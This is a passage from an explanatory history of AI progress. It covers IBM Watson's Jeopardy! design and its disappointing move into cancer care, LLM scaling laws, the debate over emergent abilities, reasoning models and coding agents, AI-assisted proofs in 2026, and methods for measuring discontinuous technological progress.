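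In 2011 Michael Wooldridge, who was chairing the main European AI conference, invited machine-learning specialists to join its programme committee and found that few wanted to. Interest and investment surged only after the successes of 2012, and Haigh writes that the investment eventually exceeded that of the expert-systems boom.

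## Watson, from the Jeopardy! match to the clinic

In February 2011, the year before AlexNet, an IBM system called Watson beat two champions at *Jeopardy!*, an American television quiz. Watson combined text search with statistical language processing, a field in which IBM had worked since the 1970s, and relied little on neural networks.

In *Jeopardy!*, the host reads a clue and the first player to press a buzzer may answer. A right answer adds the clue's value to the player's score, and a wrong one subtracts it. Players therefore need to think of an answer and judge how likely it is to be right.

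### One clue, step by step

*Building Watson* (Ferrucci, Brown and colleagues, 2010) describes the system's design. One of its example clues is "He was presidentially pardoned on September 8, 1974", and the answer is Richard Nixon, whom Gerald Ford pardoned.

**Analysing the clue.** Watson first looked for the focus, the part of the clue that the answer should replace. Here the focus is "He", because replacing it with "Nixon" gives a true statement. Most clues also name the type of answer, as in "this maneuver", but about 12% have only a word like "it" or "this", or do not refer to the answer at all.

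Several search engines then looked for related text in Watson's stored encyclopaedias, dictionaries, news articles and books. Watson had no internet connection during play. It took several hundred names and phrases from the results as candidate answers, and a quick filter reduced them to about 100. The initial list had to be long because Watson could not recover an answer that the search had missed. The right answer was among the top 250 candidates for about 85% of clues, so even perfect scoring could not have raised Watson's accuracy much above 85%.

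Watson gathered evidence for each remaining candidate answer by searching again, this time for text that contained the answer. For "Nixon", one result was "Ford pardoned Nixon on Sept. 8, 1974."

More than 50 small programs scored the evidence. One counted the words that the clue and the passage shared, and another measured their longest matching stretches. Both gave "Ford" and "Nixon" nearly the same score, since the passage contains both names. A third compared grammatical structure and scored "Nixon" higher, because the clue is about the person who received the pardon and Nixon is the object of "pardoned". Other programs checked dates and places. For a clue about a man who became a tax collector in 1594, Watson could reject Thoreau, who was born in 1817.

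**Combining the scores.** Watson merged different names for the same answer, then combined the scores using weights it had learned from old clues with known answers. In a simplified version with invented numbers, suppose "Nixon" scores 0.9 for shared words and 0.9 for grammar, while "Ford" scores 0.9 and 0.2. If grammar has three times the weight of shared words, "Nixon" gets 3.6 and "Ford" gets 1.5. If 80% of past answers with a total near 3.6 were right, Watson's confidence in "Nixon" is 80%.

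**Deciding whether to buzz.** Once both opponents have answered wrongly, a contestant with confidence *c* on a clue worth *D* dollars gains *cD* − (1 − *c*)*D* on average by buzzing, which is positive only if *c* is above 50%. Earlier in the clue, a contestant who stays silent may lose the money to an opponent. *Analysis of Watson's Strategies for Playing Jeopardy!* (Tesauro, Gondek and colleagues, 2014) calculates that an average human contestant should therefore buzz at about 43% confidence early in a game. Watson's own threshold rose when it was ahead and fell when it was behind, according to *Watson’s Lead Developer* (Gianchandani, 2011), a report of a talk by David Ferrucci, the project's leader.

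On one processor, all this took about two hours per clue. But Watson could examine the candidate answers separately, so IBM spread the work over 2,880 processor cores. That cut the time to about three seconds, close to the 2.5 seconds that a perfectly even split would give.

Outsiders found it hard to tell how much of this amounted to understanding. Watson correctly answered a clue about something that hangs on a wall and shows the right time twice a day even when broken. Brian Hayes wrote in American Scientist that he could not tell whether Watson had reasoned about clocks or had found the phrase in a list of riddles.

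IBM's tests partly answer his question. *Tools and Methods for Building Watson* (Brown, Epstein and colleagues, 2013) reports that the final system got 71.1% of 3,508 unseen clues right, and 50.0% without any of the evidence-scoring programs. So clue analysis and search alone were enough for most of its right answers. The scoring programs together added 21 percentage points, but removing any single one lowered accuracy by less than one point.

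### Four years of measured gains

IBM executives had suggested the *Jeopardy!* project to various groups in the company for several years, and most people thought it was impossible. Ferrucci (2013) recalls that his group estimated in a feasibility study at the end of 2006 that the project would take three to five years; it took a little over four.

IBM started with a question-answering system that already ranked among the best in government tests. After the team spent four weeks adapting it to *Jeopardy!*, the system got only 13% of clues right. Even on the 5% of clues where it was most confident, it was right less than half the time.

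Storing the answers in a database would not have helped much. In a sample of 20,000 clues, the team found 2,500 types of answer, and the 200 most common covered less than half the clues. Watson could look up the answer directly in a database for fewer than 2% of clues.

The team also spent many months adding published methods to the old system, with little effect. In late 2007, the team adopted a new design that made scoring programs easy to add and test together. Researchers then kept a change only if it improved the whole system's performance on clues they had not seen. They ran more than 5,500 experiments in three years.

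| System or player | Share of clues attempted | Share of those answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| IBM's older system, December 2006 | 100% | 13% |
| Watson, end of 2008 | 70% | about 70% |
| Watson, 2010 | 70% | about 85% |
| Watson, final system | 100% | 71.1% |
| Typical winning contestant | 40–50% | 85–95% |
| Ken Jennings during his 74-game winning streak | 62% | 92% |

Watson's 70% is not directly comparable with Jennings's 62%, because the human figures include only clues where the player buzzed first, while Watson had no competition in these tests.

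The share of all clues answered correctly rose from 13% at the end of 2006 to over 50% by mid-2008, and then to 71.1% in the final system. It gained at least 37 points in the first year and a half and at most 21 in the next two and a half years. The fastest progress came well before the public saw Watson, and by 2010 the team was reporting that its gains had slowed.

Some of the early rise reflects a weak starting point, because the older system was built for differently worded questions. But Watson improved on the government test, TREC, as well as on Jeopardy! Two earlier systems designed for TREC got less than 50% of its questions right. Watson's software got about 35% before the team adapted it, over 60% after a few weeks of work in 2008, and 67% in 2010.

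Practice games gave IBM a good idea of how Watson would do on television. Between October 2009 and March 2010, Watson won 47 of 73 games against ordinary former contestants. That autumn an improved version won 39 of 55 against much stronger players, so it was likely, but far from certain, to win the televised match.

### The match

Watson's opponents were Ken Jennings and Brad Rutter, who had won more money on the show than anyone else. They played two games in January 2011 at IBM's research laboratory, and the games aired over three evenings in February. Watson finished with $77,147, Jennings with $24,000 and Rutter with $21,600.

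Watson's most famous mistake came at the end of the first game, in the category "U.S. Cities". The clue asked for a city whose largest airport is named for a World War II hero and whose second largest is named for a World War II battle. The answer was Chicago, but Watson, which had bet only $947, wrote "Toronto". Its confidence was 14% for Toronto and 11% for Chicago, so it would normally have stayed silent, but every player has to answer the final clue.

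Watson had learned from old games that category titles were unreliable guides to the type of answer, and it had no fixed rule for using them. The team had tried such rules. After Watson repeatedly failed to name a month in the category "Months of the Year", Ferrucci had the team restrict its answers to the twelve calendar months. Watson then missed a clue about Ramadan, the ninth month of the Muslim calendar. Expert systems had also failed when a case fell outside their rules.

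The buzzer helped Watson considerably. A light shows when players may buzz, and anyone who presses too early has to wait about a quarter of a second before trying again. The best human players anticipate the light. Watson waited for it, but could then press within 10 milliseconds. *Computer Wins on 'Jeopardy!'* (Markoff, 2011), in the New York Times, reported that Watson buzzed first on 24 of the 30 clues in one round. Both opponents said this advantage was not necessarily unfair, and Rutter said he had beaten Watson to the buzzer a couple of times.

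Tesauro and colleagues expected Watson to win the buzzer about 70% of the time when it and two top champions all tried to buzz, whereas three equally fast players would each win a third of the time. They also estimated that the ten most successful players in the show's history tried to buzz on 85.5% of clues and were right on 91.5% of those, or about 78% of all clues, compared with 71.1% for Watson. The figures come from different sets of clues, but they suggest that the best people still knew more of the answers and that Watson won partly because it was faster on the buzzer.

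On a few hidden clues in Jeopardy!, only the player who finds the clue may answer, after choosing how much to bet. In IBM's simulations, better betting on these clues also raised Watson's chance of winning a game, from 61% to 67%.

The progress since 2006 was real, but beating two champions on television was weaker evidence of language understanding than it seemed. *Weighing Watson's Impact*, in Communications of the ACM, quotes an industry analyst who called Watson "the most significant break-through of this century". Ferrucci was more modest, saying that the breakthrough was in combining existing techniques and that in understanding language "we have only scratched the surface".

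### The promise to doctors

IBM planned to announce, on the day after the final broadcast, an assistant that would answer doctors' questions. Columbia University and the University of Maryland were to help develop it, and Nuance Communications was to add speech recognition. Markoff reported that the assistant might be available in as little as 18 months.

IBM had already tried Watson on medicine. Ferrucci (2010), in slides also titled *Building Watson*, describes running the *Jeopardy!* system unchanged on 188 diagnosis questions from a quiz for doctors. The questions, such as "Skin rash associated with Lyme Disease", were much like *Jeopardy!* clues, with a short description and a single right answer. The slides also describe a far harder goal, moving from specific questions to a patient's entire medical record.

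Journalists often promised more than IBM did. Business Insider wrote that "Dr. Watson is on call" for anyone with a computer or mobile phone. O'Reilly's *David and Goliath*, a chapter from a book by the physician Robert Wachter, says the media came up with the "Dr. Watson" story and IBM's staff avoided it from the start. Ferrucci described a system that would offer a doctor several possible diagnoses, show the evidence for each and ask for more information, but leave the decision to the doctor.

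Even so, the 18-month estimate was much too optimistic. Four years after the match, IEEE Spectrum's *IBM's Dr. Watson Will See You...Someday* reported that the predicted revolution in medicine had not yet happened, though Wachter saw "some headway".

IBM's 2006 forecast for Jeopardy! had been about right, but that task had a clear target, thousands of past examples and an existing system to measure against. The forecast for medicine was not based on a comparable record of progress with real patients. Good results on short questions encouraged people to expect success with patients, an example of the first-step fallacy.

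### What happened in hospitals

The best-known failure was at the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston, which spent $62.1 million developing a system with IBM and then abandoned it. An audit found that the hospital had skirted its university system's purchasing rules, according to The Cancer Letter's *Lynda Chin’s abandoned $62 million IBM Watson collaboration didn’t follow standard procedures* (2017). That finding is evidence of poor management but does not establish how well the software worked.

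There is more evidence on Watson for Oncology, which IBM developed with Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York. Doctors entered a patient's details, and the program sorted possible treatments into "recommended", "for consideration" and "not recommended".

The review article *The impact of artificial intelligence in medicine on the future role of the physician* reports that Watson had taken in nearly 15 million pages of medical text by the end of 2015. However, its recommendations came from doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering, who trained it by telling it how to treat patients with particular characteristics. Like an expert system, it depended on specialists to supply its knowledge and keep it up to date.

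Most studies measured how often the program agreed with a hospital's own doctors. *Leveraging artificial intelligence to support surgical oncology multidisciplinary team decision-making*, a 2026 systematic review, covers 26 studies from five countries. Agreement ranged from 23.2% to 95.83% and was generally lower for advanced cancers, older patients and places with limited access to the recommended treatments.

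The results also depend on what counts as agreement. *Artificial intelligence (AI) in medicine, current applications and future role* reports that overall agreement in a study of 638 breast cancer patients was 90%, but that it was nearly 80% for cancers that had not spread and 45% for those that had. An overall rate cannot be higher than the rates in both groups, so these figures must use different definitions. One likely explanation is that the 90% includes treatments marked "for consideration" and the lower figures do not.

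Agreement with expert doctors is a weak test of a medical program. A program that always agrees with them may help less experienced doctors, but experts learn nothing new from it. When the program disagrees, either side may be right, and finding out which requires following what happens to patients. Scientific American's *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care* found that IBM had published no scientific papers on how the technology affected doctors and patients.

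Some results were better. Researchers at the University of North Carolina used Watson to look for genetic changes in tumours that might affect treatment. Diagnostics World News (2017) reported that for about 25 or 30 patients, Watson pointed to a gene that others had not classed as relevant, and that the human team agreed about 85% of the time. This task suited Watson better, because a search of published research can turn up a reason to consider a gene, which a specialist can then check.

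In January 2022 IBM agreed to sell the data and analytics part of its Watson Health business to the investment firm Francisco Partners, which renamed it Merative. Much of this business came from health-data and imaging companies that IBM had bought, so the sale reflects IBM's wider strategy as well as the results of the Jeopardy! technology.

IBM's *Watson, ‘Jeopardy!’ champion* gives a more positive account of Watson as a whole, stating that roughly 70% of the world's financial institutions use it and mentioning work on weather forecasts and satellite images. But Watson had become a brand for many products. The *Jeopardy!* system could not interpret pictures, and IBM and the show's producers had agreed to leave out clues that depended on them. Sales of Watson's image software are therefore poor evidence that the quiz system's method carried over to other fields.

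### Why the method did not carry over

Watson improved at Jeopardy! because the team could test almost any change within hours, using many thousands of clues with known answers from old episodes. A patient's record does not show which treatment would have been best, and specialists often disagree about it. Business Insider repeated a report that clinicians had spent 14,700 hours refining Watson's medical decisions. That is about seven years of full-time work for one person, but it produced far fewer examples than the Jeopardy! archive.

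The quiz also suited a search engine. The text collection for the first experiment contained the answers to more than 90% of the sample clues. But no textbook states which treatment is best for a particular 80-year-old with two other illnesses and an allergy. In *WatsonPaths*, IBM researchers Lally, Bagchi and colleagues (2017) likewise explain that Watson matched passages to a question, and that in some important applications the questions are not about single facts.

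Medical records were also very different from Jeopardy! clues. A clue is one or two complete sentences, while a record may contain years of notes by many people, with abbreviations, contradictions and missing test results. Watson would have to identify the question in a record before trying to answer it.

Mistakes also do more harm in the clinic. If a wrong answer does *k* times as much harm as a right one does good, answering is worthwhile only when confidence is above *k*/(*k* + 1). In *Jeopardy!*, *k* is 1 and the threshold is 50%. If *k* is 9, the threshold is 90%. Popular Science's *IBM’s Watson Makes the Move From Answering Trivia Questions* (2011) pointed out that 80% confidence was enough for a bet but left a one-in-five chance that a patient had something else. IBM responded by showing doctors a list of possibilities. The threshold then mattered less, but the list had to be useful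 to doctors who already knew the likely diagnoses.

### How LLMs answer open questions

LLMs later answered open questions with a single trained network instead of Watson's many separate programs. Watson's designers wrote over 500,000 lines of code, and the system used machine learning mainly to weigh the programs' results. An LLM writes its answer a piece at a time and does not need a list of candidates or a passage that contains the answer, so it can compare two treatments for an unusual patient even if nobody has written about that combination.

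Many LLM products still use Watson's approach of searching for documents first, then base the answer on them, which makes it easier for readers to check. Watson had the advantage of attaching a confidence score to each answer, and its designers had tested those scores on thousands of clues. An LLM can write a fluent but wrong answer with no such warning. LLMs made it much easier to ask a computer an open-ended medical question, but finding out whether the advice helps patients still takes clinical studies.

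## Large language models and why steady gains looked sudden

Developers first train an LLM on a single task, predicting the next word of a text. IBM's earlier speech models predicted each word from only the two before it, while an LLM can use thousands.

A program first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network takes in a stretch of tokens and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Backpropagation then adjusts the connection strengths to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Nobody has to label the data, because the correct next token is already in the text.

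Researchers measure the error with the loss. If the network gave the right token a probability *p*, the loss for that token is −ln *p*. A probability of 5% gives a loss of about 3, and a probability of 20% gives about 1.6. Networks that predict better tend to gain other abilities too, because lowering the loss requires learning more than grammar. For example, a network that cannot add has little chance of predicting the next few tokens after "4237 + 5487 =".

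The transformer, the 2017 design behind nearly all LLMs, relies on a mechanism called attention. For each token, the network scores how relevant the earlier tokens are, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and mixes in information from those tokens according to their weights. Suppose a story mentions "Alma Reyes" once and "Alma" again two pages later. One part of the network, called an attention head, marks each token with the token before it. At the second "Alma", another head gives a high weight to any token marked as following "Alma", such as "Reyes", which raises the probability that the next token is "Reyes".

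### Loss as a power of compute

In 2020 researchers at OpenAI and Johns Hopkins University found that the loss falls in a very regular way. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers with up to 1.5 billion parameters, or adjustable connection strengths, on text from web pages that Reddit users had recommended. When they used compute as efficiently as possible, the loss followed a power law:

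*L* = (*C*₀/*C*)^0.05

Here *C* is the compute and *C*₀ is a constant. Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or about 0.89, a cut of 11%. Halving the loss takes about a million times as much compute.

An 11% cut turns a loss of 3 into 2.67, which raises the typical probability of the right token from about 5% to 7%. That is a small gain, but the trend held over several orders of magnitude, and the shape of the network hardly mattered. Companies therefore had a reason to expect returns from a far larger model before they paid for it. The law also implied that they should spend most of the extra money on size. With ten times the compute, the best plan was a model about five times as large, trained on about twice as much text.

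The formula implies that enough compute would bring the loss close to zero, which is impossible because nobody can fully predict what a person will write. Kaplan and colleagues knew that the curve had to flatten eventually, and later researchers added a constant floor to the formula, as *Scaling Laws for Linear Complexity Language Models* (2024) recounts. The slope can also differ between settings, so *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, treats scaling laws as local fits to data.

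The law also predicts only the average loss, not the size at which a model will be able to add, translate or write a working program.

### Small gains per step, large gains per task

Many useful tasks take a series of steps, and one mistake can spoil the result. If a model gets each step right with probability *p*, independently of the others, and never corrects itself, it gets all *n* steps right with probability *p*ⁿ.

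| Accuracy per step | Success on a 20-step task | Task length at which success falls to 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1% | about 3 steps |
| 90% | 12% | about 7 steps |
| 95% | 36% | about 14 steps |
| 99% | 82% | about 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 98% | about 693 steps |

Raising a model's accuracy on single steps from 99% to 99.9% barely changes its score on a single-step test, but it makes the model useful for tasks ten times as long. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this arithmetic to argue that short tests can give a false impression of slowing progress.

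The table can also make progress look more sudden than it was. Raising accuracy per step by nine points, from 90% to 99%, means removing nine errors out of ten, which may take several generations of models. If the error rate per step starts at 20% and halves with each generation, success on the 20-step task rises quickly but over several generations, from 1% to 12%, 36%, 60% and 78%.

Real models also break the formula's assumptions. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words, each with a number, then named one word at a time and asked for a running total. Nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time, but in one group that answered without reasoning, even the best model fell below 50% accuracy within 15 steps. When the researchers planted mistakes in the record of earlier answers, the models made more mistakes afterwards. Accuracy per step therefore fell as the task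 went on.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

By 2022 researchers had seen many abilities that large models had and small ones lacked. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called these abilities "emergent" and argued that nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating from smaller models' results. In one test, a model must judge whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance, and its designers suggested that the type of network might be the cause. Google's PaLM, a much larger model of the same general type, later scored above chance.

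The best-known example is three-digit addition. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) reports that a model with 6 billion parameters got 1% of sums right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%.

In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that the choice of metric creates such jumps. Exact-match scoring gives no credit unless every digit is right, so each sum is like a task with several steps. For a three-digit answer, overall scores of 1%, 8% and 80% correspond to about 22%, 43% and 93% accuracy per digit, if errors on each digit are independent. The uneven gaps in model size also matter. Going from 6 billion to 13 billion parameters is about one doubling, while going from 13 billion to 175 billion is nearly four. Per doubling, the score on whole sums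 rose about three times as fast in the second interval as in the first, while accuracy per digit rose more slowly.

Multiple-choice scoring can create a jump in another way. If a model's probability for the right one of two options rises from 45% to 55%, its score on that question goes from 0 to 1. More than 92% of the emergent abilities that researchers had identified in BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, were measured with either exact-match or multiple-choice scoring.

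Schaeffer and colleagues then rescored the same GPT-3 answers by counting how many tokens were wrong, and most of the sudden jump in performance disappeared. They also generated more test questions and found that even the smallest models were slightly better than chance. A model that is right once in a thousand times appears to have no ability if the test has too few questions.

Berti and colleagues object that counting wrong tokens is a poor measure of arithmetic. An answer of 2724 instead of 9724 has one wrong digit but is off by 7,000. Such errors are a good reason not to rely on the model for calculations, but three correct digits are still evidence that it has learned part of the procedure. A stronger objection is that smooth underlying improvement helps little in predicting jumps in accuracy. Wei and colleagues had already found that the loss on several tasks improved while accuracy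 stayed near chance, but they could not tell from the loss when accuracy would rise.

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) found thresholds that a change of metric did not remove. For *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, they trained more than 30 models and gave them twelve tests. On eight, scores improved from the beginning as the loss fell. On the four hardest, which covered examinations and mathematical word problems, scores stayed near chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, then began to climb. On the two examination tests, the threshold remained when the researchers measured the probability of the right answer instead of accuracy. But scores rose gradually after the threshold, so this is stronger evidence that improvement started late than that it was sudden.

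Chance can also make steady gains look sudden. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of small transformers to add long numbers. Models of the same size differed only in their random starting point and the order of their training examples, yet they split into a group that mastered longer sums and a group that failed. Above a minimum size, the share that succeeded rose gradually with size. A company that trains only one model at each size may therefore see a jump even if the odds of success changed smoothly.

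*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) looked inside models with 14 million to 410 million parameters, using ten different starting points for each size. One task was to continue a repeated sequence, which requires much the same copying as the "Alma Reyes" example. Each model that learned the task did so abruptly, when its attention heads settled into the right pattern. When the researchers copied those patterns into a version of the model saved just before the change, that version gained most of the ability. Larger models learned the pattern earlier on average, and every model with at least 160 million parameters learned it.

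The sudden change inside a single training run is therefore real, at least in small models. Average scores rise more smoothly because a benchmark combines many skills that different models learn at different times, so the separate jumps average out to a gradual rise. Berti and colleagues describe an analysis of thousands of published models in which none of twelve benchmarks showed a sharp transition with size. Researchers still disagree beyond these findings, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the suddenness as contested.

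All this evidence concerns jumps that appear as models get larger or during training. These become jumps from year to year only if companies greatly increase scale between releases, as OpenAI did in 2020.

### GPT-2, GPT-3 and ChatGPT

OpenAI's GPT-2, released in 2019, had 1.5 billion parameters and could write several coherent paragraphs. GPT-3, released the following year, had 175 billion, about 117 times as many. Under the scaling law for model size, which has an exponent of 0.076, that increase would cut the loss by about 30% if the model had enough data.

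The gain was easier to see in what GPT-3 could do. Given a few English words with their French translations, followed by another English word, it could supply the French for that word. This technique, called few-shot prompting, let users set a new task by typing a few examples, without training the model further. One model could now do jobs that had each needed a separate program. But GPT-3 was mainly a service for developers, and most people never tried it.

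OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The company had trained the model to follow instructions and hold a conversation, using people's ratings of its answers, so users no longer had to phrase a request as text to be continued. Developers had already been able to use closely related models for months. The larger change was that anyone could now type a question into a free web page.

People who had never used GPT-3 saw several years of progress at once when they first tried ChatGPT, released in November 2022. GPT-4, a large improvement in the model itself, followed less than four months later, in March 2023. The public thus saw two generations of models in one winter, although researchers had watched steady gains since 2019. Attention surged when people got access, so the surge is poor evidence of when the technology improved.

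In the same months, people also came to expect that GPT-5 would be as big a leap over GPT-4 as GPT-4 had been over GPT-3.

### Talk of a slowdown, 2024 and 2025

GPT-5 was also late. *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence* (2025) describes the delay. In December 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that the project was behind schedule and straining OpenAI's computing capacity. In February 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, offered GPT-4.5 as a stopgap. GPT-5 came out on 7 August 2025.

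Later that month Cal Newport argued in The New Yorker that AI progress was slowing, and he summarised the article on his blog in *What if AI Doesn’t Get Much Better Than This?* Up to GPT-4, he wrote, the large gains came from pretraining, in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text. By late 2024 companies were gaining less from scaling up pretraining, so they turned to post-training, which refines a pretrained model for particular kinds of task. He compared pretraining to building a car and post-training to souping it up, and expected the shift to bring narrower gains.

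GPT-5's reception seemed to prove him right. Within days, more than 4,000 ChatGPT users signed a petition to bring back an older model. The critic Gary Marcus called GPT-5 "overdue, overhyped, and underwhelming". Goldman (2025), in *GPT-5’s model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI*, described anger at the router, the software that sends each question to a version of the model. Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt* collects headlines from the time, including "Is AI hitting a wall?" in the Financial Times.

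A column in Advisor Perspectives (2025) asked whether an AI winter had come, meaning a slowdown in tangible progress and not necessarily a fall in investment. This is nearly the reverse of the winter of the late 1980s, when money and interest collapsed while statistical methods kept improving.

Much of this evidence was about the product rather than the model's capability. A petition for an older model shows that people liked that model, and a badly chosen router can make a strong model look weak. But GPT-5 did trail a competitor on some tests. It scored 9.9% on ARC-AGI-2, a hard set of visual puzzles, against 16% for Grok 4.

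How large an advance GPT-5 seemed also depended on which model it was compared with. The step from GPT-4 was large, but the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out in *GPT-5* that the advance looked small because two earlier OpenAI models, o1 and o3, had already delivered much of the improvement. OpenAI had spread one generation's gains over several releases with confusing names, which left little new in GPT-5 itself.

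### Reasoning models and agents

Both o1 and o3 were reasoning models. An ordinary LLM does a roughly fixed amount of calculation for each token, so it can do little calculation if it has to answer at once. A reasoning model first writes out intermediate steps, which lets it do more calculation and use earlier results. Researchers had known since 2022 that asking a large model to show its steps helped with mathematics. Developers of reasoning models went further and trained them by trial and error, rewarding attempts that led to right answers.

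A month after GPT-5 came out, Sinha and colleagues measured the effect by asking models to do many steps of the running-total task in one go. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that answered directly, failed at four steps. R1, the reasoning version of the same model, managed more than 100. Claude 4 Sonnet managed 432 and GPT-5 more than 2,100. Reasoning models also made no extra mistakes after seeing earlier errors. The researchers supplied the plan and all the facts, so this artificial task measures little besides reliability. But GPT-5 completed about five times as many steps as its nearest competitor, a difference that casual users would hardly notice in a chat.

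An agent is an LLM that uses tools to do things such as run programs and edit files, and continues until a job is done. It must therefore be reliable over many steps. In November 2025, three months after the talk that progress had hit a wall, programmers began to report that coding agents had suddenly become good. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) collected their accounts. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, wrote that coding agents "basically didn’t work before December and basically work since". The writer Paul Ford, who used to run a software company, converted a large data set for a friend and estimated that he would once have charged $350,000 for the work.

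These are reports from enthusiasts, and their dates differ by a month or so. Benchmark scores from the same weeks did not jump. OpenAI's new coding model, released on 19 November, scored 77.9% on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix real software faults. The previous best was 77.2%. Willison's explanation fits both the reports and the scores. He thought the models had become "incrementally better" in a way that crossed "an invisible capability line", beyond which many harder problems became possible. If an agent finishes a job 40% of the time, checking and repairing its work may take longer than doing the job by hand. At 80%, using the agent saves time, and programmers can change how they work within a week.

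Newport was therefore right that the old method had weakened but wrong about what would follow, because post-training delivered large practical gains, starting with tasks such as programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answer. Rodney Brooks's point that every method eventually stalls also holds, but progress continued because reasoning was already working when returns from pretraining declined.

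### Capability in late 2026

By late 2026, the strongest models could carry out long programming jobs with little help and solve some of the most famous open problems in mathematics.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* (Yates, 2026) quotes his statement that he found it "working with Claude", the company's LLM. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument.

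Volunteers checked the proof within a day. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), they confirmed that the formal statement correctly expresses the hypothesis, that the code compiles, and that it proves exactly that statement. They then ran the proof through several independent checking programs, two of which have been mathematically proven unable to accept a false argument. The communities declared "full confidence" in the result.

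People do not yet understand the proof. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that versions in ordinary language ran to more than 250,000 pages.

The Riemann result was one of several such results that autumn. In September OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow and, like the Riemann hypothesis, carries a million-dollar prize. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger Navier–Stokes solution on the day of the Riemann announcement. OpenAI had also released 377 mathematical results in October, most of which its model had produced from a single prompt.

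The Riemann proof took months of repeated work, with an expert guiding Claude. It is evidence of what a very good mathematician and a model can do together, while the October results are better evidence of what a model can do alone. The proof also shows how steady work can produce sudden news. Even a proof that is 95% complete does not establish the result, so the public record went from no proof to a full proof in one day.

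Mathematics has another advantage, which the formula *p*ⁿ leaves out, because software such as Lean can check each step. A model that is 80% accurate per step completes 20 steps without a mistake only 1% of the time. But if a checker catches each wrong step and the model can try again, it needs an average of 1.25 attempts per step, or about 25 for the whole task, and it will nearly always finish. The hard part is then finding a route that leads to the theorem. Software tests give programmers a weaker kind of checker. A doctor choosing a treatment has nothing comparable, so a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would be only weak evidence that the same model would give good medical advice.

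## Measuring whether progress is uneven

Researchers who want to know whether AI capability improves in jumps have to study long series of measurements, because a single result such as the Riemann proof has no earlier trend to compare it with.

### Counting jumps in years

AI Impacts, a research project on how AI may develop, studied whether progress is uneven in technology in general, partly to judge how likely abrupt progress in AI is. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports results for 37 trends, such as the height of buildings and the speed of crossing the Atlantic. The researchers measured each jump by how many years the earlier trend would have taken to produce the same gain, usually extending that trend as a straight line or as exponential growth.

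Explosives are a simple case. Over about a thousand years, the best explosives went from half as effective as TNT to twice as effective. In 1945 the first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as effective as TNT. If the earlier progress was linear, the jump equaled about three million years of progress at the old rate. If it was exponential, effectiveness had doubled every 500 years, and the eleven or so further doublings would have taken about 5,600 years. The two estimates are very different, but both are far more than a century.

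Grace counts nuclear weapons among ten "large" and "robust" discontinuities, jumps that clearly stood out from the earlier trend and equaled more than 100 years of progress at the earlier rate. The list also includes the first Egyptian pyramid, the first transatlantic telegraph and the first intercontinental missile. Five more events equaled between 10 and 100 years of progress. Another 48 departed from the trend by at least ten years, but those trends were so irregular that she did not find the departures remarkable.

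None of the ten large jumps is an advance in AI. Grace lists AlexNet among the cases without a robust discontinuity, which fits the rough estimate that its 2012 result was worth a little over four years of progress. Ten large jumps in 37 trends is a poor estimate of how common jumps are, because the project was looking for abrupt progress and probably examined more abrupt trends than a random sample would contain. Grace also warns that much of the data is unreliable and that the method involves many judgements.

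One of those judgements is which curve to extend. The steamship *Great Eastern* seems to have weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, which put it about 400 years ahead of its time if growth is assumed to be linear or exponential. But the size of British warships had been following something closer to a hyperbola, a curve that in this case rose towards infinity in the late 1860s. Measured against that curve, the ship was only 11 to 13 years early. Growth then stopped following the hyperbola, and by many measures nobody built a larger ship for some forty years.

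A jump can also come from slow progress that the measure does not record. In 1919 the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic was about four times as fast as the best ocean liner. Aeroplanes had been getting faster for sixteen years, but none had the range to cross, so they were left out of the record of crossing speeds. If the Wright brothers' 1903 aeroplane had been able to make the trip, it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships.

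Superconductors, materials that carry electricity without resistance when cold enough, show a third pattern. In 1986 researchers found a new family of them. The first worked at a temperature not far above the old trend, but within two years others worked at four times that temperature. Grace found that a jump is often the start of a faster trend. A test of AI progress therefore has to measure changes of pace as well as jumps.

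### One scale for many benchmarks

Models soon reach the top of any single AI benchmark, so the research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The method comes from Ho and colleagues' *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025).

The method estimates every model's ability and every benchmark's difficulty together. Epoch AI explains that a model is rated more capable if it does well on hard benchmarks, and a benchmark is rated harder if capable models do badly on it. Overlapping results keep these estimates from being circular. If model A beats model B on one benchmark, and B beats C on another, the index can place A above C even though A and C were never tested on the same benchmark.

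In its basic form, the expected score of a model with ability *C* on a benchmark with difficulty *D* is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

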